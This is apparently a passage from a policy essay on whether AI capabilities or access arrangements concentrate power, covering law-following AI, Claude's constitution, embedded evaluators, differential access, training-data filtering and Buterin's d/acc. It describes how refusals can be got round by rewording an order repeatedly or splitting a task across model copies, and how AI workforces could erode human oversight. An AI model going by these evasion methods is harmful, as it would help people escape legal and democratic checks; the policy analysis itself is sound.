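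The plotter can also reword the order and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 64%, whereas a general who hears an illegal order twice may report it. With two models whose mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both obeyed a given order would fall to 0.25%. This is a good reason for governments to buy military AI from more than one provider, as Forethought recommends.

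Law-following AI also protects people only as well as the law does. Russia's biometric rules exempt law enforcement, so a system that followed them carefully might still help the police find protesters. A ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order legal. The safeguard's effect therefore depends on its setting, as a capability's does, and it is most useful where courts and legislatures already work fairly well.

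Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, goes beyond the law. Under it, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Because AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, Claude is also meant to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse as a person might.

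To decide whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider process, accountability and openness. A fair process might be winning an election or building a better product, rather than committing fraud or getting around constitutional limits. Accountability means that courts, voters or the press can still check the power afterwards. Openness matters because people who rely on secrecy are often trying to escape one of those checks. Claude's constitution also has a firm rule against helping anyone take an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society.

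With this approach, Claude can judge each use of a capability without a list of capabilities that concentrate power. It can analyse location data to plan a bus route, but should refuse to analyse it to find people who attended a protest so that officials can secretly punish them. The Henan officials would have failed on all three counts, because they used a health measure to block a protest, gave the depositors no real way to appeal and hid their purpose.

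But a model often can't detect the purpose of a task. Someone could divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, with one copy of Claude matching names to phone numbers and another sorting the numbers by location. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so it may not govern a model the company trains for a specialised customer. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can change it.

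A model that refuses on grounds of legitimacy is also harder for a government to trust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried during the May hearing on the Pentagon's designation that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That is a fair complaint about a model that fails at random, but a model that refuses to help with a coup is doing what the safeguard is for. Customers could more easily distinguish random failures from deliberate refusals if they could read the model's rules before signing the contract. Law-following AI has an advantage here because the laws are already public.

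### Evaluators inside the companies

Rules built into a model don't help if the people who train it can secretly remove them. Customers can't see whether a company's executives are using a version without safeguards, so someone independent has to check from inside the company.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators place in banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

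These evaluators can see much more than outsiders, and publishing what they find may let others contest it. They can't stop a use or punish anyone, so comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI company that invited evaluators voluntarily can presumably end the arrangement. The company would have to do so publicly, however, and the evaluators' sudden departure would be a warning.

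### Can oversight survive the loss of the people who provide it?

All these checks depend on oversight staying in place while people use the capability. The strongest objection is that some capabilities destroy that oversight. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with a loyal AI workforce also gets rid of the people who could have leaked or refused his orders. Oversight would then not make automated enforcement fairly safe, because it wouldn't last.

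There is a little evidence that this has begun. In the Chinese study, police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Policing is still far from fully automated, because someone has to read the output and make the arrests, but fewer officers now have to face a crowd and decide whether to obey orders.

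A loss of oversight may also be hard to see. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) quotes an MIT economist who expects autocracies to look less violent as their technology gets better at discouraging unrest before it starts. Anyone who judged oversight by counting beatings and shootings could then conclude that it was improving.

In the earlier invented table, loyal automated enforcement had an effect of +10 percentage points under oversight and +30 without it. Suppose that each year the holder has a 10% chance of using the system to escape oversight for good. After five years the chance that oversight survives is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the expected effect is

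0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 30 = +18.2

A government that adopted the system because +10 seemed tolerable would be accepting nearly twice that. Flaw-finding also scores worse without oversight, but it replaces few of the people who provide oversight, so its effect under a court is less likely to worsen over time.

Forethought replies that no single party can remove every check alone. Its examples of checks include government oversight and terms of service that developers enforce technically. A president can replace a general with a machine, but he can't vote in place of the legislature or rewrite a model that a private company controls. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many other safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that efficient, well-justified safeguards will be harder to remove, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying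 to seize power.

The Pentagon dispute gives this reply mixed support. Hegseth could not delete Anthropic's two clauses, but he could order the company's products out of the department within 180 days, and another supplier might accept his terms. A supplier's refusal constrains a government only if the other capable suppliers also refuse, or if a law requires all of them to. The courts were harder to get around because no official could replace them, but they ruled against the government once and for it once.

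Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders, since judges have no army. If AI systems do the officials' work and obey only the president, judges can still issue orders, but nothing will happen. If the systems obey valid court orders even when the president objects, judges may have more control over the government than they do now, because no official can quietly ignore an order.

The same ability to do officials' work could therefore weaken or strengthen a court, depending on whose orders take priority. Legislators would have to settle this before AI systems take over this work, because a president whom every system already obeys could refuse a later change.

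## What each answer implies for which AI work to speed up

Legislators can decide whose orders a government's AI systems obey, but developers decide much earlier which systems to build and who to offer them to. No developer has enough researchers to work on everything at once, and the three views imply different priorities.

### If access decides

On the access view, a developer can build whatever capabilities are useful and put its effort into deciding who gets them, when and on what terms. It doesn't need to sort capabilities by whether they concentrate power.

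Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* how a developer can let people use an AI model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model file on its own servers and applies two kinds of controls. *Use controls* limit who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around those limits.

Shevlane thinks that publishing part of a model is a poor substitute for keeping it on a server and letting people use it there. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't do anything with it unless they found a replacement for that code online, and then they could use it however they liked. When a model stays on a server, the developer can allow some uses, block others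 and change the rules later.

Structured access is a method of restriction, and a developer still has to choose whom to favour. In a 2025 report on cybersecurity, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" and described three approaches:

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones | As many defenders as possible, sometimes through open weights |
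| Manage access | Medium-risk ones | Vetted users, with more freedom for those the developer trusts most |
| Deny by default | The riskiest, such as a system that gives a criminal gang the hacking skills of a state | A few selected defenders |

To choose between them, the developer grades its model's hacking skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should treat it as a 5. So even a scheme for managing access starts by sorting capabilities, though by how much harm a criminal could do with them.

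Giving fewer people access to a capability the more powerful it is makes sense as protection against criminals, but the resulting exclusive access also makes a coup easier. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments get access.

Davidson and his co-authors advise sharing such capabilities with several independent parties, which would reduce this danger. The number of parties matters less than whether one person can cut them all off. About 200 organisations could use Mythos 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic switched it off for all of them because of a single government letter. Three institutions, such as a court's technical staff, a legislature's auditors and a press-freedom group, might be a better check than those 200 if each had a model from a different developer.

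Open weights go furthest, because nobody can take back a file that people have downloaded. But Shevlane doubts that distributing AI widely distributes power. Someone who downloads a model can use it as she likes but has no say over how others use it. He thinks users would gain that say only if developers kept control of their models and the public could influence the rules. He is right that downloading a model doesn't give users that say, but it does take away the developer's power to cut them off, and the June shutdown showed how much that power can matter.

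### Gatekeepers and short head starts

Someone has to decide who gets restricted access, and critics object to giving anyone that job. Konwinski objected to AI companies having it, and the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to governments having it too. The institute argues that tiered access gives large, well-known firms an advantage, and that companies will spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to stay in favour instead of on better products.

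It also argues that the restrictions don't keep the skill from attackers. Aisle, a company that sells software repair, gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing the best-known flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, and finding a flaw there is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

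The institute's alternative is to let everyone buy the best models at the same time. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same AI, and the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix the flaws it finds. The argument works for a bank with a large security team, but hospitals and water companies are in a worse position. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that these organizations have to keep their systems running all day, so they often can't install a fix when it arrives. If everyone gets the model on the same day, a criminal can use it that afternoon while the hospital waits for a safe time to restart its machines.

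Shevlane suggests that governments or independent civil-society bodies could set the standards for access, or that one expert organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may use each one. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for its agencies, its contractors and the operators of critical infrastructure, because companies lack its classified intelligence about threats. That would probably help hospitals. But it would also let the government decide who may defend themselves, when citizens may need protection from their own government most. Public criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would keeping the decision away from any agency that carries out hacking.

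Another objection is that restrictions don't last. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and warn that criminals or foreign states could also steal a model or train their own on its answers. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on hacking tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics argued that people should worry less about Mythos because GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about crime, but very little evidence about power, because a security service quietly reading journalists' messages would not cause a visible catastrophe.

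By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the people who proposed differential access, were putting much less weight on restricting access. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time but does not cure anyone. They estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months, and argue that governments and developers should use those months to get defensive tools to the organisations that most need them.

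For example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that the new model can find, and its maintainers can repair 100 a month. An eight-month head start lets them repair 800 before attackers catch up, but a three-month head start only 300. If better tools double the speed of repair, the maintainers can repair 600 in three months. An AI developer can do little to lengthen the head start, which depends on how soon rivals build a similar model or thieves steal this one, but it can help maintainers repair flaws faster.

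Ee and Kraprayoon recommend that governments decide which defenders to help first, such as the operators of power and water systems. They also recommend that developers favour skills that mostly help defenders, such as writing patches and keeping track of which machines an organisation owns, and suggest training models on data chosen for this purpose. Finally, they say defenders need staff and money, because a hospital can't do much with access if it has nobody to use it. With the second recommendation, a strategy that began with access now also involves choosing which capabilities to build.

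### If capabilities decide

If some capabilities concentrate power no matter who holds them, better terms of access won't help, and developers should delay those capabilities or never build them. They can do this only if they can build useful capabilities without the harmful ones.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*. He thought helpful and dangerous methods were so closely related that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). His evidence was military secrecy, which he thought could keep classified science separate from open science for perhaps five years. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten years.

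Clancy replies that a few years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Five years would be a very long delay when rival models arrive within months. So even if von Neumann was right to be pessimistic about keeping technologies apart permanently, it could still make sense to try to keep them apart for a while, though even that may not be possible with AI.

AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which might suggest that nobody can speed up one capability without speeding up the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten tests and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in their scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests.

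Other results are more mixed. The same analysis of 19 models reports almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which needed two or three factors to explain the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number predicts most scores well, but cites an analysis with a second factor. That factor describes models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

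Even a perfect correlation between skills wouldn't show that they are inseparable. Taller children know more words because they are older, but teaching them fewer words wouldn't make them shorter. AI models differ greatly in size and budget, and a bigger budget improves nearly every skill. *Quantifying construct validity* reviews several studies, in one of which the most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The scores come from models whose developers tried to improve everything, so to find out whether a skill can be left out, someone has to try building a model without it.

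In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained suspicious terms. In one version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance in one format. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

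The researchers also retrained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the models still resisted learning it. This resistance lasted for 10,000 steps of retraining, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more finely, removing individual words and phrases about medicine while trying to keep the closely related subject of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, with the filtered model matching an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the computing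 power. Filtering worked better as models got larger, which is encouraging, but the largest models in both studies were tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford's had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion.

Filtering depends on labeling the text correctly, which is difficult with trillions of words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of it, which the developer can then delete. This method can work even if some labels are wrong.

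These experiments show that some harmful skills can be separated from useful ones. It is less clear whether the method would work on the capabilities that matter for power. Facts about a dangerous virus appear in a small share of documents, but software flaws are mistakes in code, and a model has to recognise bad code to write good code. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks at all. If so, Anthropic could have prevented the model's hacking skill only by making it worse at programming.

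The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that the skill came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A developer could more easily leave out such training. Anthropic experimented with reducing the hacking skills of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, during training. The model was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview but also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how well the experiment worked.

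O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering training data removes knowledge but not tendencies, such as producing toxic text. If so, a developer can't stop a police system from obeying one person by deleting documents about obedience, and has to train the system to behave differently.

Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered questions well when given a relevant passage. This could be an advantage for a developer that keeps its weights private, because the company could control who gets the skill by giving only trusted users a library of sensitive material to use with the model.

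Where filtering does work, nobody can get the removed knowledge from the model, including the developer's own executives. Restrictions on use don't limit the developer in this way. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards bring its results on hacking tests down to about those of an older model, but the company and its chosen partners can still use its full hacking abilities. Filtering may also let a developer publish the model's weights, since removing a little dangerous biology before training could make it safer to give everyone a model that is useful for thousands of other things.

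However, refusing to build a capability achieves little if someone else is about to build it. If a rival will have it in four months, a developer that abstains delays it by at most four months and gives up the chance to decide who gets it first. Abstaining makes most sense when the other leading developers would also abstain, or when the capability takes so much specialized work that few of them would attempt it.

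### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that are better for defence than for attack and that spread power instead of handing it to an elite. He calls this *d/acc*, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He introduced the idea in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

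In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains why he wants both. If people spread technology widely but ignore defence, they risk constant conflict until someone offers protection and stays in charge permanently. If they build defences under central control, the centre may be the danger. He also rejects a general slowdown, because growth has done so much good and because anyone who cheated on the slowdown would get ahead.

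His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and cryptography that lets people prove something about themselves without revealing anything else. He wants tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy, so nobody has to assume that good people are in charge.

Buterin therefore labels technologies directly, which proponents of the third view warn against. But his standard is close to that view's first verdict, since a tool that is safe whoever is in charge has an effect in the same direction in every plausible setting. An air filter nearly meets this standard, because it protects a dissident's lungs as well as a minister's, and it is hard to see how a government could use one to dominate anybody.

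Other technologies on Buterin's list need more care. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which thousands of people's devices test the air for a new virus and share the results, so that a personal AI can recommend the safest restaurants. The same network could also help the police find out who was in a room. He adds cryptography to limit this, but then the label applies only to that design, and someone has to check that the government doesn't order a different one. A technology can also be defensive without decentralising power, as when better security protects a dictator's computers.

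The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that extremely capable AI may be only a few years away, in which case speeding up good technologies isn't enough and someone has to slow down the dangerous ones. He first suggests making people legally liable for harm. This would include the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. To make this possible, large AI computers could contain a chip that lets them run only if three international bodies all sign a weekly permission.

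The permission would cover every such computer or none, so the three bodies couldn't use it to favour one company or country. That is an advantage over the selective access Anthropic and the US government arranged in June. But it would give an international committee a great deal of power, since any one of the three could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

Buterin later added a remedy that concerns access, so he doesn't rely only on picking the right technologies either. In a December 2025 essay, he proposed that societies "mandate more diffusion", according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. One method is to let people build products that plug into a dominant company's service without its permission, such as a different app for reading the same social network.

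### Three projects

If both capability and setting matter, a developer should give a fixed label only to capabilities whose effect has the same sign in every plausible setting. For the others, it has to choose the project and the terms together. The views disagree most about automated enforcement:

| Project | If access decides | If capabilities decide | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Build it and choose the first users carefully | Delay it, and build repair tools instead | Build it with repair tools, and avoid exclusive access |
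| Automated enforcement | Build it and share it among independent institutions | Don't build it | Hold it back until it obeys the law and courts can check it |
| Helping large groups negotiate | Build it and release it widely | Speed it up | Speed it up, and let participants check how it works |

**Finding software flaws.** This capability can concentrate power or spread it, depending on the setting, so a permanent label would sometimes be wrong. Delaying it would also achieve little, because the skill seems to come with good programming and rivals are only months behind. Developers can still choose which parts to improve first.

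Ee and Kraprayoon think AI has so far helped much more with finding flaws than with developing patches. OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for every Linux flaw they exploited, which suggests that writing patches is becoming easier too. But someone still has to test each patch and install it on machines that can't easily be shut down. In 2024, as Ee and Kraprayoon note, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Tools that test patches and install them safely, which are of little use to spies, should therefore come first.

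Next, the developer should make finding flaws cheap enough for small maintainers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a less capable model that a volunteer can afford may protect more people. The developer should work on skill at writing attacks last. Defenders need some of that skill to check that a flaw is real, but it helps a security service most. The developer should also withhold the model from all security services until the people who maintain the software have it.

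This order assumes that people install the repairs. Where most phones no longer receive updates, a developer would have a stronger reason to keep the skill away from the country's security service for as long as possible.

Wide access does the least to spread power when the technology is automated enforcement. Shevlane compares such technologies to handcuffs. Letting everyone buy handcuffs doesn't spread the power to arrest people, because only the police may legally use them. Similarly, an employee can't put her boss under AI surveillance. Sharing an enforcement system with a court might let the judges study it, but they still wouldn't command the police.

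A developer can't avoid creating the necessary abilities, since any good general model can read reports and many can recognise what is in a picture. But the developer can decline to build them into a working system, which requires someone to connect the model to police databases and cameras, give it authority to act, and train it to obey a particular office. These are separate projects with their own engineers and contracts, so von Neumann's problem is smaller here than for flaw-finding.

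The most dangerous work is training an AI system to obey one office regardless of the law, and the developer should refuse to do it. The developer should first work on systems that reliably refuse illegal orders and on records that a court can read without the police department's help. If these safeguards work, the police could still use AI to find a missing child. Otherwise, the developer should wait, even though that would also delay useful applications.

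As in the Pentagon dispute, one company's refusal may only delay the government until it finds another supplier. Shevlane notes that structured access would let developers deny AI to governments that want it for repression, but this also fails once the government has its own copy. It could help if developers asked for a law that binds every supplier.

**Helping large groups negotiate.** Buterin mentions several tools that help people make judgements together. On pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software looks for groups of people who vote alike and for statements that different groups support. Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful. More capable AI could read a million comments, suggest a compromise and explain to each person what they would gain or lose from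 it.

Such tools should help large, scattered groups most, because these groups now find it hardest to negotiate. Five big retailers form only ten pairs, so their directors can easily meet and negotiate directly. Ten thousand small suppliers form almost 50 million pairs, and most of them have never met. If AI makes agreement easy, the suppliers gain an ability that the retailers already had.

But these tools could also concentrate power. A cartel, or the factions that keep a dictator in office, could use the same software to settle their disputes. A government that runs the only consultation can choose the questions and use its own AI to decide what "the public" said. For an overseen organiser, the plausible effects might range from a large dispersal of power to a small concentration, which would put the tools under the third verdict, too uncertain to label.

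A developer should probably speed them up anyway, because the likely benefit is larger than the likely harm and some of the harm is preventable. If the organiser publishes the votes, without names, and the method for counting them, an opposition party can run its own analysis and object when the official summary is wrong. Participants should also be able to propose questions. It is easier to include these safeguards at the start than to demand them later from a government that likes the results.

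An extra engineer may also make more difference working on software that helps large groups reach agreement than on flaw-finding. Banks, software companies and armies will pay for flaw-finding whether or not any one developer works on it, but ten thousand suppliers who can't yet agree on anything would first have to agree to buy the software.
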